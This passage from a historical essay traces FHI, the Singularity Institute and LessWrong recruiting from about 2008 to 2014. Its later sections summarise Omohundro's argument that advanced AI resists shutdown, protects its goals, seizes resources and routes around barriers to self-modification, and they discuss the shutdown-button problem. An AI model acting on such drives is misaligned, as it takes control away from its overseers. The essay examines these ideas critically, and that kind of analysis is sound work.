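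During the conference FHI passed round an informal survey, which became its first research report, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Reports*. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
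|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI and nanotechnology weapons had the highest medians for extinction. For war, the median fell from 30% for a billion deaths to 4% for extinction, but for AI it was 5% for both. The participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone.

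These numbers are unreliable. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability after seeing it broken down into separate causes.

The survey had no question about how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100, so two people who disagreed about most of what matters for policy could both have answered 5%. One might have thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of then killing everyone, while the other was certain it would arrive and fairly confident it would be harmless.

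The participants were also not a neutral sample, since people who attend a conference on catastrophe presumably take catastrophes more seriously than most. But judging by the programme, few of them had a professional reason to promote AI as a danger. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, add that people at a conference may influence one another's answers. They rate surveys of this kind as medium for rigour and low for usefulness. The 2008 survey was weak evidence, but the field had nothing much stronger. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential risks, and every one that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

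Sandberg and Bostrom also asked participants what they would recommend to policymakers. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least much smaller arsenals. Participants disagreed about emerging technologies, including AI and nanotechnology. Some would have avoided funding them, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get them first.

### Whole brain emulation

FHI did some of its most original work outside the usual academic channels. On 26 and 27 May 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, a particular interest of Sandberg's. The subject bears on AI because a working emulation would put a human-level mind in a computer without anyone having to design that mind. Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote a "roadmap" of what it would take to make emulation feasible, which FHI published in 2008 as one of its own technical reports.

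FHI published the roadmap itself, on a subject with no obvious academic department. About three years later, the roadmap had 15 citations on Google Scholar. This is not many, but only one of the 22 journal articles that FHI chose to highlight from 2008 to 2010 had more, although those articles were supposed to satisfy other academics. The second most cited article had five.

Emulation has remained a small and specialised field. Many of the original participants returned to Oxford for a second workshop in 2023. Sandberg, assessing his own project, writes that much of what they had imagined in 2007 was by then practical reality. However, nobody had emulated a human brain.

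### Managing the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute did not have to satisfy a faculty or an EU grant officer, so its direction depended heavily on who ran it. Timelines credits Emerson's leadership with the Singularity Summit, the move to the Bay Area and Thiel's support, all of which helped the Institute become better known and better funded. After Vassar succeeded Emerson in early 2009, the Institute played down OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010.

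The Institute took on a lot in 2009 for an organisation with three salaried staff. LessWrong and the Visiting Fellows programme both started that year, and in April Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, his long series of blog essays on rationality. In October the Institute held its Summit in New York. At about the same time it launched The Uncertain Future, a website that turned visitors' own estimates about future technology into a mathematically consistent forecast for the next hundred years. Nearly all of this was outreach or recruitment rather than research on how to make an AI friendly.

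In November 2009 Amy Willey, who had started as an intern in September, discovered that someone had been embezzling money from the Institute. The Institute lost $118,803, equal to nearly a fifth of its income for the year. It is not clear who took the money. Timelines quotes a statement that blames "a contractor", but elsewhere attributes the theft to two former employees. The Institute hired Willey as chief compliance officer in December, partly because of her discovery, and made her chief operating officer four months later.

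The charity lost a large sum for its size, and it was a new intern who discovered the theft. This does not prove that the managers were careless, since embezzlers also steal from large organisations with proper accounts departments.

The Institute's freedom also let it take up projects far from its main subject. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky about a "Persistent Problems Group", which would assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as diet and nutrition. The idea understandably appealed to people who cared about rationality, but it had very little to do with AI. The Singularity Institute was under no outside pressure to do this work, whereas FHI did work of doubtful relevance because it needed grants.

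Timelines credits Luke Muehlhauser with turning the Institute around. He arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He made the organisation more professional and improved its reputation with donors, and in 2012 it began publishing monthly newsletters. Vassar left that year to start a company that gave personalised medical advice. The Institute also gradually separated its research from its other activities. The group that taught rationality took the name Center for Applied Rationality in 2012, and that December Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the Summit. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that the Institute, by then called MIRI, would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

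### What each institute had to show for its money

Kaj Sotala, a contributor to LessWrong, wanted to know which institute would make better use of his donations. His *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) lists what each had produced and leaves out means to those results, such as fundraising and new staff. He took FHI's achievements mostly from its own report on those years. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he went through its blog and list of publications. He counted citations with Google Scholar, which includes authors citing themselves and some pages that should not count.

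| Output, 2008–2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and chapters | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations of papers | 59 for the articles, 15 for the emulation roadmap | 1 |
| Books and long works | 3 books | The Sequences, about a million words |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted; far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted; far fewer |
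| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | None listed |
| Events | 3 workshops and symposia | A Summit each year, one more in Australia, and several smaller events |
| Online | None counted | LessWrong, with over a million visitors; The Uncertain Future |

Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall" and thought it might be the better place for his money, though he noted that FHI was less focused on AI. He was not very sure. The Singularity Institute was changing quickly, and two of its main activities, writing the Sequences and supporting general AGI research, had already ended.

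Neither money nor staff numbers explain the gap. By Sotala's figures, the Singularity Institute had revenue of $426,000 in 2008 and nearly 50% more in 2009, so FHI was richer, but not several times richer. FHI reported that Bostrom and Sandberg were its only research staff for half of the two-year period, because Rebecca Roache was on maternity leave and her new colleague had only just arrived.

The citation count is less impressive than it looks, because one paper on cognitive enhancement accounts for 39 of the 59. A draft had been on Bostrom's website since 2006, so the paper had had longer than the others to collect citations. *Human Enhancement*, a book that he edited with Savulescu, had another 22. FHI counted three books, but two were the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, and the third was a paperback of a book from 2002. The articles, the roadmap and *Human Enhancement*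 had 96 citations in total, nearly two-thirds of them to the two works on enhancement. FHI's academic success in these years therefore came largely from a subject that its staff were about to leave.

Several readers similarly objected in the comments that some of FHI's people were not especially interested in existential risk. One example was Eric Mandelbaum, whom FHI had chosen from more than 170 applicants in 2010. He worked mainly on the philosophy of mind, and one of his papers was about Locke's answer to the old puzzle of whether a blind man who gained his sight could recognise shapes by looking at them. He left in July 2011 and took an ordinary philosophy job. Another reader wondered how much of FHI's work was research its academics would have done anyway, changed slightly to fit the institute's goals.

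Others thought that Sotala was comparing things with different purposes. FHI held small academic meetings, while the Summit was for the public. One commenter recalled a recent Summit in New York with an audience of close to a thousand, many of them scientists, investors or talented students. Citations are also much easier to count than people whose minds the Sequences changed, so the comparison may have favoured FHI simply because its results were countable. But one reader argued that other academics can cite a paper and be taken seriously, which they cannot do with a series of blog posts.

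LessWrong was hard to attribute to one institute, and both claimed credit for it. Sotala credited it to the Singularity Institute because it was largely Yudkowsky's creation. According to a commenter, FHI had mainly contributed an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias.

A commenter who worked for the Singularity Institute saw the two institutes as complementary. He thought FHI could lend the subject credibility, while the Singularity Institute could try strange things that a university would not. He was glad to have that flexibility, but said he knew of no other philosophy institute that had published as much original and important work as quickly as FHI. His view seems fair to both institutes, although it does not help a donor choose between them.

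For a donor, past output mattered less than what an extra gift would buy, which at FHI was researchers. A two-year appointment cost about $200,000, including office space and travel. Shulman estimated that every two or three such hires would give FHI one person as useful as Sandberg or Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with FHI but was not paid by it. On these figures, each researcher of that quality would cost between $400,000 and $600,000 for two years. Donating could also be awkward. One American reader found that he would have to give to a separate organisation and write in FHI's name. He was not confident that the money would reach FHI, and left his existing donations as they were.

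## How newcomers were found

FHI found researchers as other university institutes do, by advertising posts and choosing among the applicants. The Singularity Institute could not do this, because it did not know which qualifications to ask for. Yudkowsky told a LessWrong reader that nobody yet had the professional skills he needed, so he looked for talent and speed of learning. He thought LessWrong was probably the closest he could come to writing a job advertisement.

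People usually came to the Institute by first reading a blog. Some readers gave money. Others started to comment, a few of the commenters visited California, and a few of those visitors got jobs.

### From the book plan to LessWrong

In 2003 Yudkowsky decided to attract programmers with a book on rationality rather than AI. He said in a later interview that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew something about how people misjudge such choices. One example is scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for a great many. He hoped that people who first learned to reason would then see why AI mattered, a plan that assumed good reasoners would come to agree with him.

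Before writing the book, Yudkowsky published his material as blog posts. He posted almost every day on Overcoming Bias, which Hanson had started in November 2006, until he finished the Sequences in April 2009. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, with his old posts as its first content. LessWrong members could write their own posts, whereas on Overcoming Bias a few main authors wrote the posts and readers commented.

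LessWrong banned discussion of AI for its first two months, through April 2009, although Yudkowsky hoped some members would work on the subject. The Institute made an exception for its own recruiting. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* includes a note that the post was exempt because it was urgent.

The Institute thought the plan was working. In its summary of 2009, which Timelines quotes, it called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its Visiting Fellows had first heard of the Institute there. Yudkowsky also said that the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. The growth is hard to credit to the blogs alone, because Thiel's donations and the Singularity Summit date from the same years. The claim about the fellows is easier to believe, since the Institute could ask them how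 they had heard of it.

### Votes, arguments and meetups

Members of LessWrong could vote each post and comment up or down, and a member's "karma" was the running total of the votes they had received. A newcomer could therefore learn within hours what the regulars thought of a contribution. In a 2011 discussion of the Institute's finances, for instance, one member completely rewrote a comment after it received many downvotes, and someone said that it was now much better.

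In one long comment thread, a commenter who had worked with DARPA, the American military's research agency, asked why the Institute recruited from "a predominantly amateur talent pool" when it could approach people at Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky replied that such people were not nearly good enough. He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, other young stars, and older stars with experience.

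Other members took the question seriously. One, a PhD student who had met many olympiad contestants, doubted that skill at short problems carried over to research, which also requires a sense of which direction will be fruitful. He added that Google wanted much the same people and had far more money to attract them.

The original commenter then asked where Yudkowsky's mathematics was, dismissed his work as philosophical mumbo-jumbo and said that his followers were feeding a delusion. Members began to treat the commenter as a troll. One remarked that a single defector whom the group visibly penalises is a good influence on everyone watching. But several members agreed with part of the complaint. One wrote that Yudkowsky's job description seemed to be "blogger" and that people who accused him of achieving nothing were right. Yudkowsky replied at some length to the point about publishing. At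 least in this thread, members punished rudeness and status claims more than disagreement.

Readers also met in person. Meetups showed whether people got on with one another, which karma could not. Readers near San Francisco could meet the Institute's staff over dinner, but those elsewhere had to make a special trip. It is unclear how many newcomers joined through meetups.

### The readers in 2009

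A member who wrote under the name Yvain surveyed LessWrong's readers when the site was a few months old. *Survey Results* (2009) covers 166 people and excludes twelve others who wanted their answers kept private.

The respondents were overwhelmingly young white men. There were 160 men and five women, and the median age was 25. Of the 158 who gave their race, 148 were white. More than half of those who described their relationships were single. Among the 138 with readable political answers, 45% were libertarians, 38% were liberals, and six people were conservatives. Most respondents were atheists, and nearly three-quarters of those who described their moral views were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results.

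The average self-reported IQ was 146. One reader doubted that any public blog was that elite, and another found the figure only slightly more surprising than people on a bodybuilding forum lying about how much they could lift.

The respondents had spent an average of nearly 14 months in the community, even though LessWrong was very new, so most of them must have come from Overcoming Bias. They had read about half of that blog, by Yvain's rough estimate, and spent about 31 minutes a day on LessWrong.

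The blog's readers held less extreme views on AI than one might expect. Their median guess for the date of the singularity was 2067, when a typical respondent would be 83. Of the 114 people with an opinion on Yudkowsky's and Hanson's rival accounts of the singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Experts at FHI's 2008 conference had given a median of 19% for outright extinction, so the readers were, if anything, slightly more optimistic.

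People who had read more of Yudkowsky and Hanson had higher karma, as did people who spent more time on the site each day. Yvain warned that he had tested a couple of hundred correlations, so some would look significant by chance, but the link with time spent was very strong. This suggests that karma partly measured persistence, so someone who wrote good comments but had little free time would have found it harder to become known.

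Long-standing readers were also more likely to accept two unusual ideas that Overcoming Bias had covered at length: the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Yvain found no such pattern for belief in God or in aliens. The posts may have persuaded people, or readers who disagreed may have left. Either way, the people who remained, from whom the Institute recruited, were closer to Yudkowsky's views than those who first arrived.

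Agreement did not always lead to action. Only three respondents had signed up for cryonics, and 99 were still considering it.

Some readers who commented on *Survey Results* were uneasy about the results. One worried about the number of engineers, who in his experience were also common among believers in junk science. He thought people used to designed systems might expect to find a master plan in everything, and that the site could become an echo chamber. A woman wrote that she had known she was in a minority but had not realised it was so tiny. She thought it might help if women wrote more of the main posts, and wished she felt "brave and knowledgeable and intelligent enough" to try.

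By late 2011 the community was much larger but only a little more varied. *Survey Results* included five women. *2011 Survey Results* included 92 among 1,090 respondents, or 8.4%, and the average age had risen by about a week.

### The Singularity Summit

The Summit was for people who would never read a million words of blog posts. The Institute founded it with Kurzweil and Thiel and held the first one at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Later Summits ran for two days in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2007, one day in San Jose in October 2008, and two days in New York in October 2009.

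The Summit was a big expense for the Institute until it began to charge for tickets. The 2007 Summit, which was free, cost nearly a third as much as the Institute's three largest donors gave that year. The audience was larger in 2009 than in 2008, although the Institute spent less overall in 2009. According to a supporter who studied the Institute's accounts, recordings reached hundreds of thousands more people online.

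The speakers covered future technology in general, but the Institute also used the event to explain its own views. In 2009 Salamon gave a talk called "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion", which made four claims: that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one will kill us and destroy practically everything we care about, and that a controlled one could save us. A blogger whose own concern was reducing suffering liked the talk because Salamon left out what he called transhumanist baggage, such as life extension. He thought such topics put off people from other backgrounds who cared just as much about the outcome.

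The Summit is harder to judge than the blogs as a way of finding colleagues. Karnofsky told the Institute's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for example as speakers, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. A scientist could give a talk on brain imaging or robotics without sharing Salamon's views. But the Summit brought in investors and established scientists, who were rare among LessWrong's readers, and meetings there later led to funding for DeepMind.

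### From interns to Visiting Fellows

The largest group of newcomers in 2008 was eleven of the Institute's summer interns, who worked under Goertzel on OpenCog, a project to build AGI. Google paid for them through its Summer of Code, a programme that funds students to write open-source software.

Early in 2009 the Institute asked on LessWrong for skilled volunteers and possible interns, and Salamon did the first screening by email. A summer project was not yet certain, and the main aim was to find out who might help. One commenter on *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* had already tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky. That had ended badly, for outside and personal reasons, and he had not seriously considered volunteering since, mostly because he did not understand the Institute's short-term goals. The last useful thing he had seen from the Institute was Coherent Extrapolated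 Volition, then about five years old.

The summer project went ahead. Fifteen LessWrong members moved into a big house in Santa Clara, near San Jose, with whiteboards and a list of projects. That was about one participant for every twelve people who had taken the survey, though many readers must have ignored it.

In December 2009, Salamon (2009) announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that the Institute would now take people all year round. She wanted applicants who were capable, serious about rationality and passionate about reducing existential risk. She also listed more than a dozen other helpful traits, including management experience, legal training, extraversion and "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". Applicants only had to send a short email explaining their interest and skills.

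She also said that more than one brilliant person had held back for fear of not being good enough, and she urged such people to apply and leave any rejection to the Institute. Tom McCabe, then in Yale's mathematics department, forwarded her call to the old SL4 mailing list.

Fellows got a room, food and, if they needed one, a flight, but no pay until a monthly allowance was introduced later. They could come for anything from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

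The fellows did both research and publicity. Some worked on decision theory and on what Salamon called "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", since the Institute did not want to help anyone build an unsafe AGI sooner. Others hoped to start an academic literature on questions such as how fast an AI might improve itself, and wrote papers on them. Fellows also planned a popular book, edited The Uncertain Future and improved LessWrong's wiki. By early 2011 they were trying to model friendliness and to work out what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's chances of settling other star systems.

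The programme's manager, Jasen Murray, and his colleagues told Karnofsky that it was mostly a way to have interesting people around for a few months, and that it had almost paid for itself in donations. At a cost of $15,000 a month, that would have required nearly $180,000 a year in donations connected with the fellows, a large share of the $250,000 to $450,000 the Institute received from everyone except Thiel. The staff may have been counting donations from people who would have given anyway, or the programme may have cost less in its first year.

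It ended in its existing form in March 2011. The Institute planned to follow it with a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to August that would focus more on teaching people to think than on giving them research to do.

A few of the visitors stayed. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, who both contributed in 2009, were still there in early 2011. They were preparing work for an AGI conference in return for room, board and the allowance.

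Luke Muehlhauser also came in as an unpaid fellow. He wrote a blog about atheism that gradually shifted to AI, and he told other LessWrong members that working on anything except Friendly AI now seemed pointless to him. When he worried about money, one of them pointed out that the fellows programme would cover his living expenses and would probably lead to a research job. Asked whether his quick promotion to executive director would look bad, he replied in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that there was no need to "pay your dues" at the institute. He said its leaders put competent and committed people wherever they would do most good. It was also a very small organisation, with few people to promote.

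### Katja Grace's route

Grace took much longer, and her case shows how little reading alone could achieve. When she tried to contact Yudkowsky in 2008, she had already read about AI risk online and was trying to work out how best to use her life.

She was travelling the world after her first degree, and in the Bay Area she met a handful of people who worried about AI. One of them argued strongly that she should put this concern ahead of the causes she already cared about, such as climate change. She did not agree, but she decided to think about it. In 2009 she came back for her longer stay and went to her first Summit, which she remembers as lively and full of people thinking seriously about the future of AI.

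In 2011 she went back to university to begin a PhD in philosophy at Carnegie Mellon, hoping it would one day qualify her for a job somewhere like FHI. She kept visiting the Bay Area and Britain. In 2013 she spent a semester at MIRI, measuring how quickly algorithms had improved in several areas of computer science, and in 2014 she joined the institute.

Six years had passed since Grace first tried to contact Yudkowsky. In that time a blog had made her curious, one stranger had changed what she thought about, and she had kept in touch through repeated visits. Nobody gave her a job until near the end of those six years. She could make the early visits because she was just out of university and free to travel. Someone with a career and children would have found the same route very difficult.

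Grace wrote her account to show that worry about AI predates the AI companies. People who visited, argued and went home unconvinced have had less reason to publish their own accounts.

### "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate"

Recruiting people who liked to argue had a drawback, which Yudkowsky described in a March 2009 LessWrong essay, *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, by comparing two fundraising appeals. At the synagogue he had attended as a boy, members called out their pledges from their seats, so everyone could hear that others were giving. Years later he ran an online appeal for a young charity, which the essay does not name, among atheists, libertarians, programmers and science-fiction fans. Most public replies gave reasons for not donating, while people who donated or admired the work told him so in private emails.

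Anyone following the public discussion would have concluded that hardly anybody supported the charity. Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which people admired lone dissent and felt embarrassed to agree aloud. Each critic might have a reasonable point, but a group whose members voice only their disagreements will look more divided than it is and will struggle to act together. He did not object to criticism, but he wanted people to be just as willing to agree in public and to join a good but imperfect project.

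Yudkowsky's diagnosis fits some of what happened later. The Institute's fundraising page on Causes, a service for Facebook users, was stuck just below $10,000 in 2011, even though that year's survey found more than a thousand LessWrong readers. But people may have stayed quiet or not donated simply because they were unconvinced. His explanation was convenient for someone seeking donations, because it blamed his audience's habits rather than his project.

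*Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* influenced at least one reader. He had pledged enough money to send one person to a short rationality course, and before giving more he checked the Institute's tax returns, expecting to find that it was losing money. The returns reassured him, and he decided to increase his donation. He then cited the essay and urged other donors to say publicly that they had given, and why.

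Yudkowsky also reached donors through fiction. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long story in which Harry thinks like a scientist. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the organisation, four named the story, according to Timelines.

### Whom the route missed

The route favoured people with a lot of free time. The Sequences take about 67 hours to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, or more than four months at the half hour a day that the average respondent spent on LessWrong. A fellow then had to live in a shared house for weeks or months, at first without pay. Students and young programmers between jobs could do this, but professors and experienced engineers usually could not, and emailing Salamon would not have helped their careers.

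It also favoured the confident, because newcomers had to argue in public with people who voted on the result. Salamon's remark about timid applicants and the woman's comment on the survey both suggest that able people stayed out because they doubted themselves. This may be part of the reason so few women took part, but not all of it, because the blogs drew on programmers and science-fiction fans, who were already mostly men.

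The Institute was aware of part of the problem. Salamon's list of traits she wanted in a fellow included "cognitive diversity", meaning any difference from the typical LessWrong member that would help someone notice what the others had missed. But she posted this request on LessWrong, and McCabe forwarded it to a mailing list for people already interested in superintelligent AI.

LessWrong members discussing where else to look mostly thought of places with more people like themselves. One suggested speaking at olympiad training camps. Someone replied that the Institute knew former members of the American mathematics and computing camps, but apparently none from other countries or subjects. Another member proposed approaching children of about twelve with very high scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, because Duke University sold their names.

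The route had also not yet supplied the team of programmers that Yudkowsky designed it to find. By 2011 the Institute was looking for broad mathematical experience rather than coding skill as such, and it kept the AI work of Yudkowsky and a collaborator, Marcello Herreshoff, separate from the fellows programme. That year Yudkowsky planned to attend an AGI conference at Google, hoping to meet people who might one day help him build a Friendly AI.

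## What so few people could research

Nobody had built an AGI, so people who reached the Institute by this route could not experiment on one and had to work from arguments about how it would behave. Two of the main arguments came out in 2008, in a conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and a book chapter by Yudkowsky. Late that year Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in public about how fast and how unevenly AI would advance. The answer affected whether three or four people could do anything useful before an AGI existed.

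### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The paper appeared in the first AGI conference's proceedings, which Goertzel co-edited. In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained the idea with the example of a robot that exists only to play chess.

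He called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The argument did not depend on the goal, or on whether programmers had built the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

Some of the chess robot's most valuable actions would be changes to its own software, since a better algorithm would improve every future game. But a careless change would do just as much harm, because a robot that accidentally gave itself another goal would neglect chess from then on. A capable robot would therefore study its own workings before altering them, and make its goal explicit so that later versions would keep it.

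Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to end up with a utility function, which scores how desirable each possible outcome is. For each available action, an agent maximising expected utility multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Agents that do otherwise can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Business competition and natural selection correct only the mistakes that a competitor is currently exploiting, but a self-improving AI could look for all its possible mistakes and remove them.

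The robot's other drives also follow from its goal of playing chess. It would protect its utility function, because it would play less chess if its goal changed. It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they are useful for almost any goal, and a goal about chess gives it no reason to spare the people who already have them.

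He gave three exceptions to the drive to protect goals. One is a contrived utility function that refers to itself, and another is a function so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable memory. The third, which he credited to Shulman, is that an agent may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and revealing this to a rival, which gives the rival a reason not to attack.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop an AI from changing itself, for instance by denying it access to its own code. If self-modification served the AI's goals, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself. He thought people should accept that these systems would improve themselves, and design them very carefully.

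Later work showed how hard it is to counteract even one drive. Burden and colleagues describe an analysis by Soares and others of an AI with a shutdown button. The AI has a reason to resist if shutting down has too low a utility, and a reason to make its overseers press the button if the utility is too high. Making the AI indifferent does not help either, because it can then take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

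The argument relies heavily on the phrase "sufficiently advanced". The drives arise only in a system that pursues a goal in the wider world and can predict what would get in the way. A chess program that considers only moves on the board does not take its off switch into account. Burden and colleagues also point out that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously maximise any utility function, so an AI could presumably match us without doing so. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, which would make highly capable ones safer than Omohundro expected.

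If Omohundro was right, a small group could immediately start studying what all AI designs had in common, without having to guess which one would succeed.

### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* called "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In a draft from August 2006, he explained that he had relied on his own analysis because, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky, 2006).

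Yudkowsky warned readers against asking what "AIs" in general will do, because people who ask this tend to infer what a machine will do from what it could do. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary futurist who reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The claims that AI will wipe us out because it could, and that it will cure diseases because it could, both leave out the AI's motive.

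Yudkowsky's point is compatible with Omohundro's predictions about nearly all AIs. Omohundro predicted intermediate steps, such as getting resources, which serve many different final goals. Yudkowsky argued that the final goals themselves could be almost anything, so somebody had to choose one and build it in correctly.

He divided the ways of getting this wrong into philosophical and technical failure. Philosophical failure means building the wrong thing. His example was a programmer who makes an AI carry out communism, or another favourite political system, because he believes it will make people happy. The AI might later learn that the system makes people miserable, but it would have no reason to stop, because the programmer had made the political system its goal instead of people's happiness.

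Technical failure means the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he warned might be untrue. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, an AI could behave well while its programmers were cleverer than it was, then do something terrible once it had options it never had in training.

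The programmers might also have little time to notice. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further nuclear splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. The team added material slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed completely once *k* passed one.

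In the same way, Yudkowsky wrote, there is a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. In the first case, one improvement produces about 1,670 in total before the process stops. In the second, the expected total has no limit. Progress in AI research could therefore look slow right up to the threshold. The comparison explains how a sudden jump could happen, but gives no evidence that AI has such a threshold or that researchers were near it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no confirmed theory to calculate with, though he thought sharp jumps were likely.

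He then sorted the possible strategies for dealing with this by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person defects, so he thought it impossible. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, and usually takes decades of political work. A local strategy needs only one group with enough skill and money. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than changing world politics.

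A local strategy could work for AI if the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence went on to determine the future. Humans had done something like this to chimpanzees, who were only slightly behind. One group would then need to build only one Friendly AI, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt and before anyone less careful. If AI developed slowly, Yudkowsky thought the same technical knowledge would still help other researchers make most AIs friendly. But a plan made for slow progress could fail completely if progress came in a jump.

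This is a reasonable argument for doing some work on sudden jumps, even for people who think they are unlikely, but a less convincing one for doing nothing else. A small group that works only on sudden jumps for ten years can't use that time to work on laws, standards or alliances, which might matter more if progress is slow.

Yudkowsky also explained why he did not work on making humans smarter first, which interested FHI. Upgrading a scanned human brain would require an excellent understanding of how brains produce intelligence, and he thought anyone with that understanding and the necessary computers could already build an AI. He compared the idea to inflating a bird to the size of a jumbo jet instead of building the jet. But he said he might switch if somebody found a way to enhance humans that was safer and easier.

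### The debate with Hanson

Hanson doubted the sudden jump. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias from November 2008, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange in a book, with the original posts taking up 55 chapters. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

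Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

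Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to testing whether a small team could pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create tools that would help a team develop still better ones. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Yet it never became radically more productive than everyone else, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved the team, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

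Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He argued that a better computer mouse made Engelbart's staff a little faster without improving their brains, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve the thing doing the rewriting. He thought recursivity also explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs should gain more from their past successes than human teams do.

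Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their exchange suggests. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A project gets further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far if rivals can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several more, including trust-busting and binding agreements to share the proceeds. They disagreed about which factors would matter most.

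Much of this depends on whether intelligence comes from a few large discoveries or many small ones. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, noting that our brains are only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet we build skyscrapers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that several modest changes to the brain had been enough to give humans language and culture, without a great change in its architecture. He also pointed to other technologies, such as locomotives. The best ones became faster and more efficient over the years, with some jumps that were each a small part of the total gain. Both men were generalising from a few cases, and neither could test his view on AI in 2008.

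### A worked example

A simple equation, given here purely as an illustration, shows how much depends on one number. Let *I* be the intelligence of an AI system and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = kI^a

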